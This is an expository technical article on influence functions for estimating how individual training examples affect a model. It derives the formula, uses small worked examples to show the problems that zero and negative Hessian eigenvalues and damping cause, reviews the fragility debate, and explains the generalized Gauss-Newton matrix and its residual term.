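# Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices in place of the Hessian in influence functions

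## What does an influence estimate compute, and where does curvature enter?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Researchers use these estimates to trace outputs back to training data and to find mislabelled examples. The calculation needs the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. It also needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to determine how far the parameters move. For deep networks, most researchers replace the Hessian, usually with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix or the Fisher information matrix.

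Influence functions come from statistics. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied robustness using essentially the first derivative of an estimator, viewed as a function of the data distribution. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measured how far the fitted coefficients of a regression move when one observation is removed. In its example of employment data for 1947 to 1962, the 1951 observation affected the fit most, although 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, so a badly fitted point need not be influential. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the diagnostics to groups of cases. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions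 to modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

### The training loss and its curvature

A model has D adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the average over all N examples:

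L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

If training also penalizes large parameters, the penalty counts as part of the loss.

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the D first derivatives of L. It points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss and is zero at a minimum. The Hessian H is the D-by-D matrix of second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂θₐ∂θ_b in row a and column b. A small step v in the parameters changes the gradient by about Hv.

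H is symmetric, so it has D mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D, each with a real eigenvalue h₁, …, h_D. An eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Near a minimum θ*, a step of length t along u_k raises the loss by about ½h_k t², so the loss rises quickly along u_k when h_k is large and barely changes when h_k is near zero. If h_k is negative, the loss curves downwards along u_k, so the point cannot be a minimum. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive is called positive definite.

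### Deriving the influence formula

Give one training example, m, an extra weight ε. The best parameters now depend on that weight:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓₘ(θ)

This is the response function, and θ*(0) = θ* is the ordinary trained model. The definition requires that a minimum exist and be unique for each ε. Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming that L is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped with no flat stretches).

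At a minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero, so for every small ε

∇L(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₘ(θ*(ε)) = 0.

Setting ε to zero gives ∇L(θ*) = 0. The total training gradient must be zero at θ*, where the calculation starts, so training must have reached the minimum.

The next step uses the implicit function theorem. If an equation in θ and ε holds at a point, and the matrix of its derivatives with respect to θ is invertible there, then the equation defines θ as a smooth function of ε around that point. At ε = 0 that matrix is H, so H must have no zero eigenvalue. The stronger condition that H is positive definite also ensures that the points on the resulting curve are minima and not saddle points.

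With the curve in hand, differentiate the equation with respect to ε, using the chain rule:

[∇²L + ε ∇²ℓₘ] · dθ*/dε + ∇ℓₘ = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears and the first is H. Writing g for ∇ℓₘ(θ*), the gradient of the reweighted example's loss, we get

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹g.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the component of g along each eigenvector u_k by its eigenvalue h_k. If g has a component of 1 along each of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the parameters move at a rate of 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where moving the parameters raises the loss on those points only slightly, one example can shift the model a long way. Any error in the small eigenvalues therefore has a large effect on the estimate.

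Shifts in millions of parameters are hard to interpret, so researchers usually follow the effect through to some measurable quantity f(θ), such as the loss on a query, a test example of interest. The chain rule gives the rate of change

𝓘_f(m) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

When f is the query's loss, a positive 𝓘_f(m) means that giving example m more weight makes the model worse on the query, and a negative value means that the example helps (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, because subtracting ℓₘ/N from L leaves the other examples' summed loss times a constant, which does not change where the minimum is. The estimated effect of removal on the query is therefore −𝓘_f(m)/N.

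Papers differ on these signs and scales. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the weighted loss, so its derivative is +H⁻¹g and removal means ε = 1/N. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) weights the example by ε/N, so removal means ε = −1. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so its positive scores mark helpful examples.

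### A regression with four points

A one-parameter regression satisfies every assumption, and we can calculate the exact answer in one line. Fitting y = θx with the loss ½(θx − y)² to the points (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 7) gives a minimum at θ* = Σxy/Σx² = 20/10 = 2. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5.

The outlying point (2, 7) has gradient x(θ*x − y) = 2 × (4 − 7) = −6, so θ changes at a rate of 6/2.5 = 2.4 per unit of extra weight on that point. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimated change in θ is −0.6. Refitting without the point gives θ = 6/6 = 1, an actual change of −1.

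| Change to the data | Estimated change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove (2, 7) | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Add a second (2, 7) | +0.60 | +0.43 |
| Remove one (1, 1) | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Add another (1, 1) | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The estimates have the right signs and ordering throughout, but their sizes are accurate only for the weak point. The error comes from the term ε∇²ℓₘ, the example's own contribution to the curvature, which dropped out of the derivation at ε = 0. Removing (2, 7) lowers the curvature from 2.5 to 1.5, so the parameter moves more than the formula predicts. Adding a second copy raises the curvature to 3.5, so the parameter moves less than predicted.

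Cook's algebra for least squares gives the exact change in θ as the removal estimate divided by 1 − vᵢ. With one parameter, as here, vᵢ is xᵢ²/Σx². For (2, 7), vᵢ is 0.4, so the estimate of −0.6 becomes −0.6/0.6 = −1. In linear regression the vᵢ add up to the number of parameters, so the correction is usually small when examples far outnumber parameters. If each of the four points occurred a hundred times, removing one copy of (2, 7) would change θ by −0.006024, compared with an estimate of −0.006.

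Estimating the effect on a query's loss adds a further approximation. At the query (1, 0) the model predicts 2, with a loss of 2 and a gradient of 2. The influence of (2, 7) on this loss is 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, so the point is harmful for this query, and removing it should lower the loss by 1.2. The loss actually falls by 1.5. The estimate understates how far θ moves, but it also treats the query's loss as linear in θ when it is curved, and the two errors partly cancel.

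### Inverse-Hessian-vector products and damping

For a neural network, the obstacle is the size of the Hessian H. Koh and Liang say that forming and inverting it takes on the order of ND² + D³ operations for N training examples and D parameters. The small convolutional network in their experiments had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian has about 7 million entries, which fit easily in memory. With 100 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, which take up 40 petabytes at four bytes each. With 52 billion parameters, it has 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

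The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP), so there is no need to form H⁻¹ explicitly. Since H is symmetric, one can compute s = H⁻¹∇f(θ*) once per query and then obtain the influence of each training example as the dot product −sᵀg, where g is that example's gradient. This saves a lot of computation when there are few queries and many training examples, though it still requires computing every training gradient.

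Finding s means solving the linear system Hs = ∇f. Iterative solvers need only products Hv, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming H, using about as much compute as a gradient. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative solver, searches for the s that minimizes ½sᵀHs − sᵀ∇f. This quadratic has a unique minimum only if H is positive definite, so that assumption matters for the computation as well as the derivation. Grosse and colleagues note that iterative solvers may take thousands of steps, which makes the iHVP one of the main uses of compute in influence estimation.

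Damping is the usual remedy when eigenvalues are too small or slightly negative. It adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inversion, so the response becomes −(H + λI)⁻¹g and each eigenvalue h_k becomes h_k + λ. With λ = 0.1, the earlier eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 become 10.1 and 0.2. The movement along the first direction hardly changes, while the movement along the second falls from 10 to 5. Damping makes the matrix positive definite only if λ exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

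Damping also changes the quantity being estimated. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the reweighted objective, which holds the new parameters near the old ones, more tightly as λ grows. In the four-point regression, λ = 0.5 would shrink the estimated effect of removing (2, 7) from −0.6 to −0.5, further from the exact answer. For deep networks, which generally violate the assumptions of the derivation, Bae and colleagues interpret the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as an approximation to a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which keeps the model near its current predictions as well as its current parameters.

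### Two ways to check an estimate

Leave-one-out retraining (LOO) tests an estimate directly by removing an example, training again, and comparing the change in the query's loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang ran this test on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test digit, predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested the small convolutional network, which had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With λ = 0.01, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. That result is encouraging but narrow, because they retrained for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, which keeps the comparison close to the original solution. Bae and colleagues compared estimates with full retraining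 and found good agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks).

LOO needs one retraining per example, and for a neural network it is also noisy. Two training runs on identical data can end with different parameters if their random initialization or data order differs, and this variation can hide the effect of one example among tens of thousands. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the reasons to question LOO as a target, along with its tendency to miss effects that only a group of examples produces.

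The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), tests an attribution method's scores for many training examples at once. One trains a model on each of M random subsets of the training data, all the same size, commonly half the data. The attribution method predicts each model's output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS for that query is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured outputs, which is the correlation between their ranks; 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The method's overall score is the average over many queries. Zhu and Cangelosi, using 100 subsets of half the data and 2,000 test points, report values for influence functions from 0.43 on photographs of food to 0.50 on MNIST.

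Training noise lowers the LDS too. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the measured output as an expectation over training randomness, which in practice means averaging several models per subset. In *TRAK*'s experiments, scores were lower with one model per subset than with an average of five. LDS values for different curvature matrices are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same retrained models. The LDS also depends only on ranks, so doubling every influence score leaves it unchanged. A curvature matrix that is wrong by a constant factor therefore gets the same LDS as the correct one, but errors in the relative sizes of its eigenvalues can reorder the predictions.

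## What goes wrong when the true Hessian is inverted?

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian H has only positive eigenvalues there. Neural networks often violate both assumptions. If H has a zero eigenvalue, no unique response exists. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the formula can give a parameter change in the wrong direction. If training stopped before the gradient reached zero, the equation from which the formula is derived does not hold. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes, and damping fixes some better than others.

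### A network with two parameters

A network small enough to work out by hand can show all of this. It multiplies a fixed input of 1 by two weights in turn, a and b, so its output is u = ab. Its one training point has target y, and the loss is ½(u − y)². With y = 4 and a = b = 1, the output is 1, which is 3 below the target.

The gradient is g = (u − y)(b, a) = −3(1, 1), so raising either weight lowers the loss. Writing matrices row by row, the Hessian is

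H = [[b², 2ab − y], [2ab − y, a²]] = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]].

The Hessian has eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and 3 along (1, −1). There is only one training point, so its gradient g is also the gradient of the whole training loss.

### Zero eigenvalues

Suppose training continues to a = b = 2. The output is 4, the loss is zero and H = [[4, 4], [4, 4]], with eigenvalues 8 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The zero eigenvalue reflects a redundancy in the network. Doubling a and halving b, for example, leaves the output unchanged, so the minima form a curve, ab = 4.

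If we now add a second example with the same input, a target of 5 and a small weight ε, the new loss is lowest wherever ab = (4 + 5ε)/(1 + ε). This is another curve, so the minimum is still not unique. The formula has the same ambiguity. The new example's gradient is −(2, 2), so the response v must satisfy Hv = (2, 2), which only requires its two components to add up to ½. Both (¼, ¼) and (10, −9½) qualify. Either one raises the output ab at a rate of 1 per unit of ε, so the effect on ab is well defined, but the effect on a alone could be anything. If the example's gradient had a component along (1, −1), no v would satisfy the equation.

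*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the Hessians of neural networks typically have zero eigenvalues, so it adds λI to the influence formula. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls classical influence functions ill-defined for such models. It avoids the inversion by sampling parameters near the trained ones and taking the negative covariance between a training example's loss and the quantity of interest. A quadratic penalty of the same form as damping keeps the samples nearby.

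Damping gives a usable answer in the example. It selects v = (2, 2)/(8 + λ), which approaches (¼, ¼), the shortest possible response, as λ shrinks. Damping is less reliable when the gradients of the training example and the query both have a component along a flat direction, because that direction then contributes to the influence in proportion to 1/λ. If both components equal 1, the contribution has size 100 at λ = 0.01 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001, so the score depends mostly on the researcher's choice of λ.

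### Negative eigenvalues

At a = b = 1, g lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore reverses it, and the predicted response is

−H⁻¹g = −3(1, 1).

According to the formula, giving the point more weight lowers both a and b. The predicted effect on the point's own loss is −gᵀH⁻¹g = +18, so the added weight appears to increase that loss. But an actual gradient step with more weight on the point would raise a and b further and lower its loss.

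The sign flips because the formula describes how a point with zero gradient moves, whether that point is a minimum or a maximum. Along a direction where the loss curves downwards, the stationary point of its quadratic approximation is a maximum, so the formula gives the movement of that maximum. With a positive definite matrix in place of H, −gᵀH⁻¹g would be negative for every nonzero g, so giving an example more weight would always lower the predicted loss on that example. With an indefinite matrix, which has eigenvalues of both signs, the predicted loss can rise instead.

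*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) cites earlier measurements of negative Hessian eigenvalues in trained networks and warns that these eigenvalues are "not necessarily small".

### Damping an indefinite matrix

Damping changes the eigenvalue along (1, 1) from −1 to λ − 1, so the predicted effect of the point on its own loss becomes −18/(λ − 1).

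| λ | Damped eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Predicted rate of change of the point's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +18 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +36 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +180 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −180 |
| 2 | 1 | −18 |
| 10 | 9 | −2 |

Too little damping makes the result worse. Raising λ from 0 to 0.9 leaves the sign wrong and multiplies the error by ten, because it brings the eigenvalue closer to zero. At λ = 1 the matrix has no inverse. At λ = 1.1 the sign is right, but the size is arbitrary because it depends on how close λ is to 1. The result is stable only if λ is clearly larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue.

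That much damping also shrinks the response in other directions, because λ is added to every eigenvalue. With λ = 2, the response along (1, −1), where the eigenvalue is 3, shrinks by 40%. In a larger network, the response along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 would shrink by a factor of 21. A λ chosen to fix a single direction of negative curvature can therefore remove much of the Hessian's effect in directions with low positive curvature. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this trade-off because, for the usual losses, it has no negative eigenvalues.

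### Why iterative solvers need positive eigenvalues

The iterative solvers used for large networks also rely on positive definiteness. Conjugate gradients works by minimizing a quadratic, but along a direction of negative curvature that quadratic falls without limit, so it has no minimum. The vector H⁻¹∇f still exists if no eigenvalue is zero, but it is a saddle point or a maximum of the quadratic.

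LiSSA, the stochastic method that Koh and Liang adopted for large datasets, builds the inverse from a series. With a step size η, the sum

η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]

approaches H⁻¹ if its terms shrink. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, each term is 1 − ηh times the one before, so the terms shrink only if h lies between 0 and 2/η. A smaller η can accommodate a large positive eigenvalue, but no positive η can accommodate a negative one.

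In the two-parameter network with η = 0.1, each term along (1, 1) is 1.1 times the previous one. Ten terms add up to about 1.6 and a hundred terms to about 13,780, while the true inverse is −1. The result therefore depends on how many terms the researcher computes. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) states that for the damped series to converge, λ and η must together bring the norm of I − η(H + λI) below 1, which is possible only if H + λI is positive definite.

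### A nonzero gradient at the final parameters

Influence functions are derived by differentiating the condition that the training gradient is zero. At a = b = 1 the gradient is −3(1, 1), so the condition does not hold, and differentiating it does not show how a minimum moves. Making the matrix positive definite does not change this.

Koh and Liang justify using the formula anyway, provided that the parameters are close to a minimum. They consider a Newton step, which jumps to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation. Let ḡ be the gradient of the training loss at the final parameters. After example m receives extra weight ε, the Newton step is

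−(H + ε∇²ℓₘ)⁻¹(ḡ + εg) ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ − εH⁻¹g.

The term −H⁻¹ḡ is the change that further training would make to the model anyway, so it is the same for every example and does not affect comparisons between them. The other term is ε times the usual influence. The approximation omits a term in which ε multiplies ḡ, and this is reasonable only when ḡ is small.

In the two-parameter network, ḡ is not small, so the omitted term, εH⁻¹∇²ℓₘH⁻¹ḡ, matters. Extra weight on the only training point multiplies the whole loss by 1 + ε, which moves neither the minima nor the Newton step. The weight's correct effect on the Newton step is therefore zero. The omitted term equals εH⁻¹g here and exactly cancels the estimated influence. A damping of λ = 2 changes the predicted +18 to −18, which has a more sensible sign but still does not describe a change in the trained optimum.

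Stopping training early is common and often deliberate, since it saves computation and can prevent overfitting. Bae and colleagues argue that in this case the effect of training for longer should not count as part of an example's influence, and they redefine the target of the estimate to exclude it.

### The early experiments and the fragility debate

Koh and Liang's convolutional network had both negative eigenvalues and a nonzero gradient. After 500,000 iterations, another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Koh and Liang replaced the loss around the final parameters with a quadratic whose curvature was H + λI, with λ = 0.01. This matrix is positive definite only if every eigenvalue of H is above −0.01, so the close match they found with retraining is weak evidence about networks with stronger negative curvature.

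Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because it needs only a small network, for which the exact Hessian can be computed. For each network, they chose the test flower with the highest loss and compared the influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining from the final parameters. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay, H was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Weight decay and damping both add a positive constant to every eigenvalue, but weight decay is also part of the loss that training minimizes, so it can leave a single minimum where there would otherwise be a flat curve of them.

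Larger networks did worse. On Iris, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Basu and colleagues then tested MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where they had to approximate the inverse with a stochastic solver. The table lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep and gives their Spearman correlations for the 40 most influential training images at the test image with the highest loss.

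| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Deeper networks do worse fairly consistently when they have weight decay. Weight decay helps less consistently, and three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each figure also comes from a single test image, and the choice of image matters a great deal. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image.

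On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining was itself unreliable. Training the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so we can't tell from the low correlations how much of the error came from the influence estimates.

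In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues challenged the conclusion. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. Basu and colleagues had partly blamed the decline on the largest eigenvalue of H, which grows with depth. Epifano and colleagues also saw the eigenvalue grow, but found no matching loss of accuracy.

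In their replication, they calculated gradients only for the last layer. An ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights of a linear last layer, so a Hessian restricted to those weights has no negative eigenvalues. The Iris result is therefore weak evidence about inverting the Hessian of a whole network. Epifano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply as models grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

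Epifano and colleagues attribute much of the apparent fragility to how researchers test the estimates. In one comparison, two networks both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates followed the true changes closely in one and deviated widely in the other. The group also questions the shortcut of retraining from the final parameters instead of from scratch. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations with both methods, so the two groups disagree about how far to trust the shortcut. Epifano and colleagues could not establish where the tests break down, and flaws in the tests would not show that the estimates are accurate.

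Neither study separated the effect of negative eigenvalues from those of flat directions, unfinished training and noisy retraining. Researchers have mostly stopped inverting the true Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the usual procedure as replacing H with a damped generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which is positive definite for any λ above zero, and evaluating it at whatever parameters training ended with.

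## What is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, and what does it leave out?

For each training example, the network computes outputs from the input and its parameters, and the loss function compares those outputs with the target. Curvature in either step contributes to the Hessian H of the loss with respect to the parameters. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the curvature of the loss function but treats the network as linear in its parameters. The rest of the Hessian is the residual term R, so H = G + R.

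### Least squares

The matrix takes its name from the Gauss-Newton algorithm, which fits nonlinear models by least squares. Suppose the network has a single output uᵢ(θ) on example i and the loss is ½(uᵢ − yᵢ)². Writing rᵢ = uᵢ − yᵢ for the residual, the chain rule gives the gradient

∇ℓᵢ = rᵢ ∇uᵢ.

Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again produces two terms:

∇²ℓᵢ = ∇uᵢ∇uᵢᵀ + rᵢ∇²uᵢ.

G is the average of the first term over the training examples, and R is the average of the second. G involves only the network's first derivatives, while R contains its second derivatives, each multiplied by a residual, the difference between the prediction and its target. The Gauss-Newton algorithm drops R because residuals are small when the model fits well.

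### Other losses

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, credits Schraudolph with extending the idea in 2002 to any loss that is convex in the network's outputs. The derivation is the same, with vectors in place of single numbers. Suppose the network has K outputs. Let Jᵢ be the K-by-D matrix of their first derivatives on example i, and dᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the parameters is then Jᵢᵀdᵢ.

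A small step v in the parameters changes this gradient in two ways. It moves the outputs by Jᵢv, which changes dᵢ by H_yJᵢv, where H_y is the output Hessian for that example. It also changes Jᵢ itself, because the network is nonlinear. The two effects give the two terms of the Hessian:

∇²ℓᵢ = JᵢᵀH_yJᵢ + Σₖ dᵢₖ∇²uᵢₖ

G is the average of the first term over the training examples, and R is the average of the second. For squared error, H_y is the identity matrix and dᵢ is the residual, so the result matches the earlier formula.

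Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, describe another way to obtain G, which is to replace the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters θ₀ and leave the loss function unchanged. The outputs become uᵢ(θ₀) + Jᵢ(θ − θ₀). Their second derivatives with respect to θ are zero, so the Hessian of the new training loss at θ₀ is exactly G.

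### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀH_y(Jᵢv).

If the loss is convex in the outputs, H_y has no negative eigenvalues, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. G is therefore positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This holds for any network, however nonconvex. G + λI is then positive definite for every λ > 0, so conjugate gradients works, and so does LiSSA with a small enough step size.

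G usually has many zero eigenvalues. With N training examples and K network outputs, it has at most NK nonzero eigenvalues, because each example contributes at most K. For a network with 100 million parameters and 10 outputs, trained on 50,000 examples, at most 500,000 eigenvalues are nonzero, so at least 99.5% are zero.

### The output Hessian for two common losses

For squared error, ½‖u − y‖², the output Hessian is the identity. Without the factor of ½ it is twice the identity.

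Classifiers usually use softmax cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the outputs into class probabilities πₖ = exp(uₖ)/Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Written in terms of the outputs, the loss is −u_c + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), where c is the correct class. The first part is linear, so all the curvature comes from the second:

H_y = diag(π) − ππᵀ

Here diag(π) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With three classes at probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1,

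H_y = [[0.21, −0.14, −0.07], [−0.14, 0.16, −0.02], [−0.07, −0.02, 0.09]].

For a change z in the outputs, zᵀH_yz equals Σₖ πₖzₖ² − (Σₖ πₖzₖ)², which is the variance of the numbers zₖ when each has probability πₖ. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in the outputs. The variance is zero when every output rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Neither output Hessian depends on the target. The target enters only through the output gradient, which is u − y for squared error and π minus the one-hot label vector for cross-entropy. Relabeling a training example with the parameters fixed therefore changes R but not G. G also equals the Fisher information matrix for these losses because the output Hessians don't depend on the label.

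For both losses, the zero eigenvalues of G also cause less trouble than those of H. If vᵀGv = 0, moving along v changes no training output under squared error, and under cross-entropy it can only shift all of an example's outputs by the same amount. Either way, every training example's loss stays the same to first order, so no training gradient has a component along v. The damped response (G + λI)⁻¹g therefore approaches a finite limit as λ shrinks. Small nonzero eigenvalues can still make the response sensitive to λ.

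### The two-parameter network again

The network u = ab with target 4 shows what each part contributes. At a = b = 1 the Jacobian is (1, 1), the output Hessian is 1 and the output gradient is −3. The second derivatives of ab form the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so

G = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and R = [[0, −3], [−3, 0]].

The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues add up to those of H.

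| Direction | Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue of R | Eigenvalue of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All the negative curvature comes from R. With G in place of H and λ = 0.1, the predicted rate of change of the point's own loss is

−gᵀ(G + 0.1I)⁻¹g = −18/2.1 ≈ −8.57.

The sign is now right, whereas H gave the wrong sign for any damping below 1. The result is also less sensitive to λ, ranging from −8.96 at λ = 0.01 to −6 at λ = 1. Like the result from the damped H, it does not describe a change in the trained optimum.

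G also leaves out the positive curvature of 3 along (1, −1). Martens points out that G is not an upper bound on H, because R can have curvature of either sign. Dropping R can therefore make the estimated response too large in some directions and too small in others.

### How large is the residual term?

The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Suppose that the second-derivative matrix of every output, on every training example, has a norm of at most β. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

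‖H − G‖ ≤ β · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖₁,

where ‖dᵢ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the output gradient's entries. The bound is small when the network is nearly linear in its parameters or when the output gradients are small. In the two-parameter network β is 1 and the output gradient has size 3, so the bound is 3, which is exactly the norm of R.

Kunstner and colleagues give this bound with the left-hand side squared. That version fails in the same example, where the squared norm is 9. The triangle inequality gives only the unsquared bound.

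A small R does not by itself guarantee accurate influence estimates, because these depend on inverses. The difference between the two damped inverses is

(G + λI)⁻¹ − (H + λI)⁻¹ = (G + λI)⁻¹ R (H + λI)⁻¹.

The inverses on either side of R magnify it most along directions of low curvature. Suppose there is no damping, and R has an eigenvalue of 0.05 along two directions where G has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1. For a gradient component of 1, dropping R changes the size of the response from 0.0995 to 0.1 along the first direction and from 6.7 to 10 along the second. Dropping R is safe in every direction only when its norm is small compared with the smallest damped eigenvalue.

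### When the residual term vanishes

R is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. It is also zero for an ordinary classifier when the influence calculation covers only the weights of a linear last layer. In both cases G equals H, so replacing H with G doesn't change the influence estimates.

Very wide networks come close to this case. Hong and colleagues point to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its outputs stay close to their first-order approximation around the initial parameters throughout training. The second derivatives in R are then negligible. This result depends on how the parameters are initialized and requires a small learning rate.

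R is also zero if the output gradient is zero on every training example. In the two-parameter network this happens at a = b = 2, where the prediction equals the target and both G and H are [[4, 4], [4, 4]].

It is not enough for the total gradient to be zero, because the contributions of different examples can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in R. Take a model with one parameter that predicts θ for one training example and θ² for another, with targets 3 and 0. The average loss is ¼[(θ − 3)² + θ⁴], which is strictly convex and has its minimum at θ = 1. The residuals there are −2 and 1, and the derivatives of the two predictions are 1 and 2, so the gradients are −2 and 2 and add up to zero. The curvature comes to

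G = ½(1² + 2²) = 2.5 and R = ½(1 × 2) = 1,

so H is 3.5. If the first example receives more weight, θ rises at a rate of 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57. An estimate based on G gives 2/2.5 = 0.8, which is 40% too high. This model satisfies every assumption behind the influence formula, so the error comes entirely from replacing H.

### Why a good fit helps less under cross-entropy

Under squared error, R shrinks with the residuals while the output Hessian stays fixed, so a good fit brings G close to H in relative terms. This argument doesn't carry over to cross-entropy, because its output Hessian also shrinks as the fit improves.

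Consider a classifier with two classes and a single output u, where the correct class has probability 1 − δ. The output gradient has size δ, and the output curvature is δ(1 − δ). The example's contributions to the two matrices are therefore

δ(1 − δ)JᵀJ to G, and δ∇²u, up to sign, to R.

The output gradient and H_y both contain the factor δ, which cancels when R is compared with G. With more than two classes, the absolute values of the output gradient's entries sum to 2δ, and the diagonal entries of H_y sum to less than 2δ. R shrinks as the fit improves, but it does not necessarily shrink relative to G.

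We can test this on u = ab by using ab as the output of a two-class classifier. The table compares R with G along (1, 1) as the error shrinks, with a = b. For squared error, the target is 4 and the error is the distance between ab and 4. For cross-entropy, the error is δ.

| Error | R relative to G, squared error | R relative to G, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.13% | 11% |
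| 0.001 | 0.013% | 7.2% |

Under squared error, the ratio falls tenfold each time the error falls tenfold. Under cross-entropy, it falls slowly, and only because making the prediction more confident requires larger weights, which increase J. Along the direction (1, −1), the ratio is unbounded because G is zero and R contributes a curvature of δ.

Damping can make the difference between G and H unimportant. If the model fits every example so well that the eigenvalues of both G and R are far below λ, then G + λI and H + λI are both close to λI, and the influence score is roughly a dot product of two gradients divided by λ.

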